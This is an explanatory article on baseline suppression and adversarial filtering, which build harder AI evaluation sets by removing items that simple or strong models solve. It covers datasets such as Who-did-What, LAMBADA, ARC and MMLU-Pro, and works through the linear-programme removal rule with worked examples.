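# Baseline suppression: building harder evaluation sets by removing items that simple models solve

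## What baseline suppression is and where it began

Baseline suppression is a way of making a test for AI models harder by removing questions. The builder of the test runs some very simple methods on a collection of questions, then removes enough of the ones those methods get right that the methods score badly on the rest. The technique comes from research on machine reading comprehension, where a program can often score fairly well without doing much reading.

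An example from *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) shows how. The passage comes from a news article about Britain's decision to let Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, go home. Pinochet is the first person named and appears twice. Jack Straw, the British home secretary, and Ricardo Lagos, Chile's president-elect, appear once each. The question is a sentence from another article, about a coming ceremony, with a name blanked out: "Chilean President Eduardo Frei will pass the mandate to XXX." The choices are Pinochet, Straw and Lagos, and anyone who understood from the passage that Lagos is the president-elect will choose him.

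A simple rule that ignores the question and picks the person named most often in the passage would choose Pinochet here, which is wrong. If the blank had stood for the man with the history of strokes, the same rule would have been right, still without using the question. Among the questions that Onishi and colleagues had collected, the rule was right 61% of the time, compared with 32% for random guessing. This is presumably because news stories keep naming the person they are about, and questions about the news tend to ask about that person.

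An **evaluation set** is the set of questions researchers use to score a model. An **item** is a question with its recorded answer, and the **answer key** is the full set of recorded answers. The **pool** is all the candidate items before any are removed. A **baseline** is a simple system or rule, such as the name-counting rule, whose score shows how well a shallow method does. A **filter model** is any baseline or model whose answers determine which items are removed.

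**Chance level** is the accuracy of random guessing among the allowed answers. For an item with *n* choices it is 1/*n*. For a whole set it is the average of 1/*n* over the items, which can differ from one divided by the average number of choices. If half the items have two choices and half have four, the average is three choices, but a guesser scores (50% + 25%)/2 = 37.5%. The items in Who-did-What have two to five choices, about 3.4 on average, and chance level is 32%, not the 29% that 1/3.4 would give. When a model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing one, chance level is close to zero.

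A **shortcut** is a pattern that yields correct answers without the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The two definitions mostly cover the same patterns, but the first shows that whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on the test's purpose. Counting names, for example, is a good way to find out whom an article is about, but it is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reading.

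However, a baseline's success on a single item does not show that the item is defective. Random guessing would get about a third of three-choice questions right. The evidence of a shortcut is the baseline's score over the whole set, 61% against 32%. Because a filter has to judge each item separately, it will remove some sound questions that the baseline got right by chance.

The Pinochet question is a **cloze task**, which means filling in a missing word or phrase. Cloze tasks suit **language models**, programs that assign probabilities to possible next words in a text. A simple kind, the **n-gram model**, predicts a word from the few before it, using counts from a large body of writing. A 5-gram model uses the four preceding words, while a unigram model uses only how common each word is. Neither model needs the passage to choose an answer. On the unfiltered Who-did-What items, choosing the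 name that a 5-gram model rated most likely in the blank scored 53%, and choosing the most common surname scored 43%.

### How the method arose

Onishi and colleagues built each item from two independent news articles on the same events. They deleted a person's name from the first sentence of one article to make the question, and used the other article as the passage. Earlier sets made from CNN and Daily Mail stories drew their questions from summaries of the passage itself, so the two were more alike. Using separate articles reduced the resemblance, but a model could still answer by counting names. Onishi and colleagues therefore removed items to "suppress four simple baselines": the person named first, the person named most often, and the two n-gram rules. They called this baseline suppression. Their procedure discards as few items as it can while holding all four baselines to about chance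 level, and afterwards each scored 32% or 33%. People still answered 84 of 100 sampled questions correctly.

In the same year, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) used a related filter in *The LAMBADA dataset*, though neither paper cites the other. The dataset is a cloze test in which the model reads a passage from a novel and supplies the last word, with no choices given. One passage ends "Jack was happy to do all of the ____". That sentence alone would allow "cooking" or "talking", but the lines before it, about an hour on an icy road, point to "driving". Paperno and colleagues wanted only words that people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence, and they paid people to check both. To save time and money, they first ran four language models over the candidates and removed every passage whose last word any of the four predicted too easily, reasoning that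 such words were probably guessable from the nearby text.

A year later, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), three of whom had worked on Who-did-What, connected the two lines of work in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*. They noted that the cost of human checking had limited LAMBADA to about 10,000 items. For training, they automatically collected 1.8 million similar passages, simply by requiring that the last word also occur earlier in the passage. They suggested that this method, perhaps combined with baseline suppression, could supply further training or evaluation sets.

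They did not carry out this suggestion, and their figures point to a difficulty with it. An annotator guessed 86 of 100 LAMBADA words but only 36 of 100 from an unfiltered sample of the same kind of text. In 12 of those unfiltered items the answer occurred earlier in the passage, and the annotator guessed only 6 of them. Twelve items is a very small sample, but if anything close to half of an automatically collected pool is beyond a careful human reader, removing the items that baselines solve will tend to raise the share of unguessable ones.

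The phrase "baseline suppression" did not spread widely. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) uses it again, for the same dataset and in nearly the same words. Later authors more often use the term "adversarial filtering", which has a broader meaning.

### Removal, replacement and adversarial writing

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) uses the term **adversarial filtering** for any method that builds a dataset by selecting candidate items on which one or more models fail. Its examples include LAMBADA, SWAG and ANLI, whose builders used quite different methods. The broad term is useful, but it groups together three practices that affect a test differently.

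Baseline suppression only removes items from an existing pool. A recent example is *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture for models that handle images as well as text. *ARCH-B* tested four models on 2,200 generated candidate questions. The 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly went on to human reviewers. Nobody rewrote questions to make them harder for the models at that stage. Because the discarded items still exist, builders who use this method can compare them with the ones they kept, or score models on a **control set**, a random unfiltered sample from the same source.

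*SWAG* replaces the false answers in each item and keeps the rest. Each item gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings, one of them real. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used a language model to write 1,023 false endings for every beginning. They trained a classifier on part of the data to tell real endings from false ones, applied it to the remainder, and replaced false endings that it identified correctly with others that it misclassified as real. They repeated this with new splits of the data until the accuracy of a group of classifiers that used only stylistic features had fallen from about 60% to near chance.

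Replacement, unlike removal, therefore depends on a supply of convincing wrong answers. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed in *HellaSwag* how much the quality of those answers matters. By then BERT, a much stronger language model, had passed 86% on SWAG. When they ran the replacement procedure with BERT as the model to fool and endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the machine-written endings were too unlike human ones. With endings from a better generator, the early GPT model, its accuracy fell below 30%.

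People wrote the items in ANLI to fool a model. The task is to decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short text. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a text and a target label and asked them to write a statement that the model would mislabel. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked that the label was right. Because the model affects what people write, there is no earlier, neutral pool of items.

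Some current tests fall between removal and adversarial writing. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the organisers rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a milder rule that accepts a submission if at most three of five models solve it. Both rules remove questions, but under the Leipzig guidelines contributors should also aim for questions that few of the models can solve, so the pool is already skewed towards questions those models fail before the filter runs. The rules also vary widely in strictness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, accepted a question written by their team if any of five models made at least one error in four tries, and the best models answer 96% to 98% of the finished set correctly on a single attempt.

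A builder can also sort items without discarding any. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) uses simple heuristics to split reading comprehension sets into easy and hard subsets. One heuristic is whether a baseline scores above zero when it sees only the first two words of the question. The paper states explicitly that the solved questions are not meant to be removed.

Evidence about one of these practices applies only partly to the others. All of them select items based on some model's mistakes, so any bias this causes should appear in all of them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied both filtered and adversarially written sets and found signs in each that the model used for selection scored unusually badly. Replacement carries the additional risk that machine-written endings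 will have a telltale style. Removal does not create such endings, though the pool may already contain them.

### Blocking shortcuts and restoring difficulty

Builders give two reasons for removing solved items, often together. The first is to block shortcuts, so that a high score is better evidence of the skill. The second is to restore difficulty when models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. The Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), starts from the second reason, since models already scored above 90% on popular tests. Nie and colleagues wanted both a benchmark that would last longer and one that would expose models relying on spurious patterns.

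Blocking shortcuts and raising difficulty can require different filters, because what a correct answer shows depends on the model that gave it. If a model that sees only the question, and not the passage, is right far more often than chance, something other than reading the passage is producing the answers. A strong model that sees everything may answer correctly by using a shortcut or by reading well, so its success shows only that the item is easy for models like it. If a builder filters with the strong model to block shortcuts, the filter will also remove good items that the model solved by reading. Filtering by counting names may not make the set difficult, since the strong model may still find the remaining items trivial.

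*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) filters separately for leakage and easiness within one pipeline. Its items are short-answer questions about figures in architecture and engineering papers. A model attempts each item four times from the question alone, twice from the caption alone, and eight times with the full input. The pipeline discards an item as leaked if the model succeeds even once without the figure, and as too easy if it succeeds in at least five of the eight attempts with the full input.

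The strict leakage rule makes sense because a blind guess at a free-form answer is rarely right. On a three-choice test, the same rule would remove most sound items, because six independent guesses would include the right answer at least once on 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%, of them.

A benchmark can also be made difficult again without removing items. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the correct answers to several questions about the same text, so that a model has to pick the right one for each question from the pool. Pooling makes the task harder, and an optional earlier step reduces shortcuts by dropping questions that a model can answer without the text.

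Bowman and Dahl doubt the value of making a benchmark harder by selecting items that models fail. They call such selection "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, partly because it can remove items that test skills the task requires but the filter model already has. The objection applies most to strong filter models, which have more of these skills. The four baselines in Who-did-What had almost no reading ability, so filtering with them selected against little of it. Whether the objection applies to LAMBADA is less clear, because its filter used language models to block a shortcut, guessing words from nearby text, but the test was also meant to evaluate language models. Paperno and colleagues conceded that standard language models "are bound to fail on it by design".

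## Choosing which baselines to filter against

A builder can usually learn more from a filter model's successes than from its failures. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) explain that if a model still answers a question correctly after researchers remove the information a skill relies on, the question does not require that skill. They replaced the words in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with ID numbers and grammatical tags such as "noun" and "verb". A model still scored 61% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, so many of those questions do not require knowing what the words mean. If the model had failed, they could not have concluded that the questions require this knowledge, because another model might have answered them without it. A single correct answer to a multiple-choice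 question is weak evidence, since it may be a lucky guess.

### Fixed rules and word statistics

The weakest filters are fixed rules, such as the two in Who-did-What that choose the person named first or most often in the passage. Onishi and colleagues used these rules and two n-gram baselines to remove 49.9% of the questions. When the name-counting rule fails on a question, it shows only that the answer is not the most frequently named person, so another shallow method may still work. Onishi and colleagues also tried a word-overlap rule, which puts each name in the blank and chooses the one that makes the question most like some sentence in the passage. They had not filtered against this rule, and it scored 47% on the finished test, where chance is 32%.

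Methods based on retrieval and word statistics cover more ground. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used two of them to divide the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 school science questions, mostly with four choices. The first searches 280 gigabytes of web text for the question together with each answer, and picks the answer with the best-matching sentence. The second picks the answer whose words occur unusually often near the question's words. For two phrases *x* and *y* it calculates

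PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding both within ten words of each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. It then averages over all pairs of phrases from the question and the answer.

Questions that either method answered correctly went into an Easy Set. This removed 5,197 questions and left 2,590 in the Challenge Set. A question about what a barometer measures was removed because many web pages say that barometers measure air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it stayed in, because the answer is luster but "mineral" occurs more often near "hardness".

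Failure here means only that these two methods, using this collection of text, chose a wrong answer, not that the question needs reasoning. Clark and colleagues estimated that a smaller collection of 14 million science sentences mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions, although their simple search could not use it. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that when simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences, enough supporting text was often available. A better search engine might therefore answer some of these questions with little reasoning.

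### Withholding part of the item

A **partial-input baseline** is a model that sees only part of each item, such as the question without the picture. The model can be very capable, because its usefulness as a filter comes from the missing information.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduces MMStar, a test of models that handle images, drawn from 22,401 items in six existing sets. Eight language models answered the items without the images, and any item that three or more got right was removed. This left 11,607 items, from which MMStar's builders picked 1,500 by hand. The rule is fairly harsh. If eight models guessed independently among four choices, three or more would be right on 32% of the items, so the filter would remove that share of even a perfectly sound set.

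*MMMU-Pro* guards better against luck. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave four text-only models ten attempts at each question in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. They removed a question if at least three of the models each answered it correctly more than five times. Even if every model repeated one random guess ten times, this rule would remove only about 5% of four-choice questions. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and reviewers dropped 70 of these, leaving 1,730. One question that a text-only model had answered correctly showed a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, and asked which group supported the Grange most strongly. The model could answer "Western farmers" from prior knowledge, without the cartoon.

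An item that defeats a model given only part of the input, such as the text, may still have a shortcut that uses a little of the missing part. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using SNLI. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items it had missed. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", for example, the model correctly answered "contradiction", because similar training examples paired children smiling at cameras with children crying. A filter that used only the second sentence would have kept that item as hard.

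A partial-input baseline's success also needs careful interpretation. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given both sentences often use the first, even though the data would let them get by without it. Removing an item because a partial-input baseline solves it therefore removes a shortcut that the models under test may not have been using.

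People can also serve as the filter. For LAMBADA, they tried to guess a passage's last word from its last sentence alone. When they fail, the sentence is not enough for an ordinary reader to guess the word, but it may still be enough for a model. As Feng and colleagues point out, people consider items one at a time, while models can pick up patterns visible only across a whole dataset.

### Brute-force search

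ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A brute-force program tries enormous numbers of possible rules until one fits the examples.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the 100 hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by variations of brute-force search. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, the builders of the second version of the benchmark removed every puzzle solved in that contest from the evaluation sets, which would be 49 of the 100 hidden puzzles. They also added new puzzles designed to resist search.

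If a puzzle survives this filter, no contestant's program found its rule with the methods and computing power of 2020. A larger search, or one with better building blocks, might find it. The filter may also remove a puzzle simply because its rule is easy, one that a person would find by thinking about the puzzle.

It is unclear from the published scores how much the filter itself achieved. The 2020 winner's program fell from 17.0% on the first version to 1.6% on the second, but in the same comparison, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model fell from 53% to 3%. Much of the program's drop therefore probably came from puzzles that were harder in general, rather than from the filter blocking search. Models have since passed the human baseline on the second version, according to *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

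### General models, and what they remove

A general model that sees the whole item is the least selective kind of filter. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) used eight small language models to filter MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. It dropped any question that more than four of the models answered correctly, which removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions. The filter removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. *MMLU-Pro* then added questions from other sources and raised the number of choices from four to as many as ten, so filtering accounts for only part of the final test's difficulty.

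Those models were small even for 2024. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) filtered against Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The builders had written 599 candidate tasks, grouped into simulated workplaces called worlds, but frontier models scored too high on them for the test to tell the models apart. The builders therefore ranked the worlds by the three models' average score on each world's 16 hardest tasks, and built the benchmark from the ten hardest worlds. They wanted a harder test, and did not name a shortcut they wanted to block.

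When a general model fails on an item, the item may be hard, or ambiguous, or have the wrong answer recorded. (The last is a particular danger for sets such as Humanity's Last Exam, which accepted only questions that all or nearly all of the leading models tested got wrong.)

The main choice in designing a filter is between a weak one, which removes items that a particular shortcut solves, and a strong one, which removes whatever is easy, including items solved with the skill the test is meant to measure. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filter models left harder subsets, so a strong filter works if the builder only wants difficulty. But Bowman and Dahl warn that such filtering tends to make a dataset less diverse, which makes it harder to defend as a test of the whole task.

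A strong model with some information withheld is often the best compromise for blocking shortcuts. In a visual benchmark, for example, a knowledgeable text-only model is good at finding ways to answer without the picture, and it cannot solve an item by looking at it. Filtering against this model still tends to remove some legitimate items, such as questions whose answers are common knowledge, even if most people would need the picture to answer them.

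### One filter model or several

A builder who uses several filter models also has to decide how many of them must solve an item for it to be removed. The effect depends on whether the models fail on the same items.

Suppose three models each answer 60% of 1,000 items correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.4³ = 6.4% of the items. Exactly one is right on 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8%, exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, and all three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6%. If their errors are identical, all three are right on the same 600 items and wrong on the other 400.

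| Remove an item if | Items kept, independent errors | Items kept, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| any model solves it | 64 | 400 |
| at least two solve it | 352 | 400 |
| all three solve it | 784 | 400 |

A panel whose models make identical errors removes the same items as a single model would. When the errors are independent, the choice of rule matters a lot, but the smaller test is no harder for a fourth model whose errors are also independent. If that model had 60% accuracy on the full set, it would still score about 60% on the 64 surviving items. A filter makes a test harder for other models only to the extent that they share the filter models' errors.

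Real models' errors partly overlap. *ARCH-B* reports that of its 2,200 candidate questions, none of the four filter models solved 147, one solved 256 and two solved 610. If the models' errors were independent, at most about 74 questions would have gone unsolved, even assuming that exactly three models solved each remaining question, which gives the lowest average accuracy these counts allow. The actual count of 147 is about twice this maximum, so the overlap is substantial. The filtering rule also matters. *ARCH-B* sent reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two models solved, but removing every question that any model solved would have left only 147.

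The difference can be even larger with a big panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the items, so removing every item that any model solved would leave 1.6%. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3%, so removing those items instead would leave about 16%.

There is also evidence that models tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. This suggests that the models share misconceptions, though it doesn't measure how often they fail on the same items. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A panel of leading models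 may therefore be less varied than its list of developers suggests. In the MMLU-Pro panel, four of the eight models were versions of Llama 2, so when all four answered a question correctly, only one more model had to do so to remove it.

Even a single filter model can find items that are hard for other models. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of describing time-series data, used Qwen 2.5 Omni alone to pick out hard questions. Five other models all scored lower on the questions Qwen missed than on a sample of those it answered correctly, but the gap ranged from 5 to 29 points.

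Another way to check is to leave a model out of the panel. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav et al., 2023) generated new wordings for a test of social bias and kept those that at least one of three models got wrong. A fourth model, not used in the filtering, scored 68.9% on the finished set, down from above 90% on the original test. Some of that drop may come from the new wordings, since the paper does not report the fourth model's score on them before filtering.

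The choice of rule depends partly on how easy the items are to guess. On four-choice questions, three models guessing independently would remove 58% of the items if one correct answer were enough to remove an item, 16% if two were required, and under 2% if all three were. Requiring every model to succeed removes the fewest sound items but leaves more easy ones in. *HeurekaBench* (2026) uses this rule to reduce the risk that models answer scientific questions from what they learned in training. It discards a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 get it right.

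### What to settle before filtering

A builder who tries several filters and keeps the one that produces the lowest scores will partly be selecting for chance results. It is better to write down four things before trying any filters.

The builder should state which shortcut the filter is meant to block, specifically enough that the claim could be proved wrong, such as "a model can pick the right name by counting mentions". The shortcut also determines what information the filter model may see. If the builder has no such hypothesis and only wants a harder test, the report should say so.

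The exact versions of the models and any text they search also matter. When Clark and colleagues gave their retrieval method the smaller collection of science sentences, its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1% to 20%, still below the chance level of 25%. The original score was so low because the filter had removed even the questions the method had answered correctly by luck. Filtering with a different collection would have produced a different Challenge Set.

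Prompts can change the result just as much. In the experiments behind MMStar, Qwen1.5-72B averaged 26.9% across six image benchmarks when given only the text of each question, and 43.6% when the prompt also included two worked examples. The builders used examples because these made the models refuse less often and answer in the right format. Without them, the filter would have kept many items only because a model declined to answer.

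Finally, the builder has to choose how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed for an item to be removed. If a model has a 60% chance of solving an item on each of ten independent attempts, a rule that removes the item after any success will almost certainly remove it. A rule that requires more than five successes will remove it 63% of the time, and one that requires all ten will remove it only 0.6% of the time. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) removed a problem only if a mid-level coding model solved it on all ten attempts, and still removed 25.1% of its Python problems.

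*MATH-Beyond* (2025) gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. It kept 181 problems that at least one model never solved, including 41 that no base model solved. Researchers commonly use these base models as starting points for further training. If the recorded answer is right, 1,024 failures are much better evidence than one that a model can't solve a problem.

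## Removing just enough items to bring each baseline down to chance

After choosing the baselines, a builder has to decide how many of the items they solve to remove. Clark and colleagues excluded all of them from the Challenge Set of the ARC science questions. Onishi and colleagues removed only enough items from Who-did-What to bring each baseline down to chance.

### From two news stories to one question

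Both articles behind each item come from English Gigaword, an archive of newswire stories. The question uses one story's first sentence because it usually names prominent people whom other stories about the same events also mention. A program deletes one name and any description attached to it. From "President Obama met yesterday with Apple founder Steve Jobs", it deletes "Apple founder Steve Jobs", because a reader who saw "Apple founder" would hardly need a passage to answer. About 8% of the stories yielded questions, about 700,000 in all.

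Next, a search engine looks for a passage, which must be a story that was published within two weeks of the first, contains the missing name and matches the question sentence well. The program rejects a story if any of its sentences shares more than 78% of its words with the question, or if the story repeats the five words just before or just after the blank. Without these rules, string matching would answer many of the questions.

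The choices are the people named in the passage, except for anyone the question already names. Eduardo Frei, for example, appears in the passage about Pinochet but is not a choice because the question names him. The program drops any item with fewer than two choices or more than five (the upper limit helps to keep out sports reports that are lists of results). It also drops near-copies of other questions and items where a surname could mean two people, such as "Clinton" in a story about both Bill and Hillary.

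Many items have only two choices. In one, the manager of the football club Tottenham hints that he will let a player leave, and the choices are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. The passage mentions reports linking Berbatov with a move, so he is the answer. A rule that picks the first person named would wrongly choose Keane. But on two-choice items that rule would be right half the time even if the order of names were unrelated to the answer.

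The four suppressed baselines were first person, most frequent person, a 5-gram model and most common surname. Onishi and colleagues trained the 5-gram model on Gigaword without the stories that closely resembled a question. Otherwise the model might have picked a name just because it had already seen the sentence. Onishi's thesis, *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension*, explains that the solved items had to be removed from the training data as well as the test data because machine learning systems easily learned the baselines' tricks from them.

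### The removal rule

The builder first runs every baseline on every item and groups the items by which baselines solved them. Let *C* be a set of baselines, and let *T*(*C*) be the group of items solved by every baseline in *C* and no others. Four baselines give 2⁴ = 16 groups, from items that none solves to items that all four solve. Each group has a keep rate α(*C*) between 0 and 1, and the builder keeps that fraction of its items, selected at random.

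If |*T*(*C*)| is the number of items in a group, the number of items kept is

*N* = Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)|, summed over all groups *C*.

The aim is to make *N* as large as possible while holding every baseline's accuracy to at most *k*, the chance level. For each baseline *i*, this means

(1/*N*) Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)| ≤ *k*, summed over the groups *C* that include *i*.

The condition is awkward as it stands, because the unknown keep rates also determine *N*, and so appear on both the top and the bottom of a fraction. Multiplying both sides by *N* removes the fraction:

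Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)| over groups that include *i* ≤ *k* Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)| over all groups.

Both sides are now sums of keep rates multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a **linear programme**, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves one with 16 unknowns almost instantly.

With *k* = 1/3, the builder must keep at least two items that a given baseline misses for every one it solves. Items that no baseline solves always stay, because they add to *N* and lower every baseline's accuracy. The builder first removes the items that all four baselines solve. If one of these had been kept while an item that only the surname rule solves was discarded, swapping the two would leave *N* unchanged and lower the other three baselines' scores.

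Few groups need to be partly kept, because at least one of the linear programme's best solutions has no more partly kept groups than there are baselines. With four baselines, at least 12 of the 16 groups can be kept whole or removed completely.

### A worked example

Suppose two baselines, A and B, are run on a pool of 1,000 three-choice items, where chance is 1/3. Both solve the same 400 items, A alone solves another 200, B alone solves a different 200, and neither solves the remaining 200. Each baseline therefore scores 60%, about the same as the two name rules in Who-did-What.

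The best solution drops all 400 items that both baselines solve and keeps the other 600. Each baseline then solves 200 of 600, exactly a third. No larger set is possible, because A misses only 400 items in the pool, and its misses must make up at least two thirds of the kept set.

| Items solved by | Pool | Best solution | Delete everything solved | Thin solved items evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
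| both baselines | 400 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A only | 200 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| B only | 200 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| neither | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 360 |
| Accuracy of each baseline | 60% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

Deleting every item that either baseline solves would leave only 200. Removing solved items at random until both baselines reached chance would keep 360. The best solution keeps 240 more than random removal because it prioritizes items that both baselines solve, and each such removal brings both baselines closer to chance.

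### Why the target is chance and not zero

Deleting every item that a baseline solves makes the baseline wrong on all the remaining items, so its picks can be used to narrow down the correct answers. On a three-choice item, anyone who knows this can rule out the baseline's pick and guess between the other two, which raises the chance of being right from 1/3 to 1/2. On a two-choice item, the correct answer is the option the baseline didn't pick.

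Suppose a baseline has accuracy *a* on items with *n* choices. Someone who avoids its pick and guesses at random among the rest will score (1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) on average. This equals 1/*n* only when *a* is 1/*n*. Avoiding the baseline's pick beats chance when *a* is below 1/*n*, and following it beats chance when *a* is above 1/*n*.

The problem is worse when two baselines score zero. Suppose that A and B pick the same wrong person on half of the 200 items in the example that neither solves. On those 100 items, ruling out that person leaves two choices. On the other 100, they pick different wrong people, so only the right one is left. Someone who knew how the builder had filtered the set could score 75% without reading the passages.

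A model can learn to exploit this if its training data show the same pattern, or if its developers know how the test was made. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a real case in VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about images. Its builders did not remove items. They divided an existing collection so that answers common in the training data for a given kind of question were rare in the test data. Teney and colleagues took an ordinary model and forbade it to give its top answer. Its accuracy on yes/no questions in the test rose from 43% to 82%, although it understood the images no better. On questions held out from the training data, it fell from 79% to 44%. (The two test scores add up to more than 100%, presumably because the researchers reported each version at the point in training where it did best.)

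Inverting a model's answers helps much less when there are more choices and the model scores only slightly below chance. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to repair a four-choice exam for Ukrainian judges by replacing the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions. When shown only the choices, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.6% before the change and 16.8% after it, below the 25% expected by chance. An adversary who avoided the model's pick and guessed among the other three choices would score (1 − 0.168)/3, or 27.7%, compared with 38.6% for following the model on the original set. Ovcharov therefore overstates the problem by saying that inversion makes the new set just as exploitable as the old one. An adversary might do better by using the model's full ranking of the choices, but Ovcharov does not report testing this.

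The rule used for Who-did-What only sets an upper limit, so a baseline could fall below chance. This didn't happen with that dataset, but a builder using other data should check for it, and can add a lower limit without making the problem harder to solve.

A single limit for the whole set can also hide differences in a baseline's accuracy between items with different numbers of choices. Suppose half the items have two choices and half have four, so chance is 37.5%. A baseline that is right on 75% of the two-choice items and none of the four-choice items scores exactly 37.5%. Someone who follows it on the two-choice items and guesses among the three choices it didn't pick on the others will score about 54%. Setting a separate limit for each number of choices prevents this, and the problem remains a linear programme.

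### A clue left by the best solution

Even when each baseline scores at chance, someone can still exploit the two together. The best solution to the example removes all 400 items that both baselines solve, so whenever A and B pick the same person in the remaining set, that person is the wrong answer.

Suppose again that A and B agree on half of the 200 items that neither solves. A guesser who rules out the shared pick will get 50 of those 100 items right. On the other 500 items, where they disagree, following A gives 200 correct answers. The total is 250 out of 600, or about 42%, even though each baseline alone scores 33%.

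*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) illustrates the general problem with a toy sentiment test made from the words "good", "bad", "not" and "very". Each word occurs equally often with positive and negative labels, so no single word predicts the label, but pairs of words still do. The paper concludes that removing every spurious pattern would require balancing combinations of words as well.

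Balancing word pairs is risky when the combination carries the meaning, as in "not good", because it removes the skill being tested along with the shortcut. Agreement between two ways of counting names is safer to balance because it can be checked without reading the question.

In the example, the builder could make the shared pick right a third of the time by keeping only 50 of the 400 items that both baselines solve, alongside the 100 on which they agree on a wrong answer. Keeping each baseline at a third would then require cutting the number of items that only one solves from 400 to 200. The set would shrink from 600 items to 450, but neither agreement nor disagreement between the baselines would help a guesser. The builder would need to record which person each baseline picked, because the 16 groups show only whether each pick was right.

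These figures are all calculated from an invented pool. Whether Who-did-What contains the same clue depends on its keep rates, which appear in neither Onishi and colleagues' paper nor Onishi's thesis. Anyone with the dataset could check by counting the questions whose answer is the person named both first and most often. If the clue exists, models trained on the dataset could learn it, because the standard training set went through the same filter as the test set.

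### What the filter did to Who-did-What

The filter removed about half of the questions. If the published scores cover the whole collection, they allow a rough estimate of which ones. For example, the first-person rule solved 60% of the original questions. Only about 16% of the original questions were both solved by the rule and kept, so the filter must have removed the rest of those it solved, about 44% of the original collection.

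| Baseline | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of removed items it had solved (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person named first | 60% | 32% | 88% |
| Person named most often | 61% | 33% | 89% |
| 5-gram model | 53% | 33% | 73% |
| Most common surname | 43% | 32% | 54% |

On average, about three of the four baselines had solved each removed item, compared with 1.3 for each kept item. The rules based on the first name and the most frequent name solved 88% and 89% of the removed items, so at least 77% of those items must have been solved by both rules. The actual filter therefore worked much as in the example, mainly removing items that several baselines solved. These figures do not show whether any such items remain.

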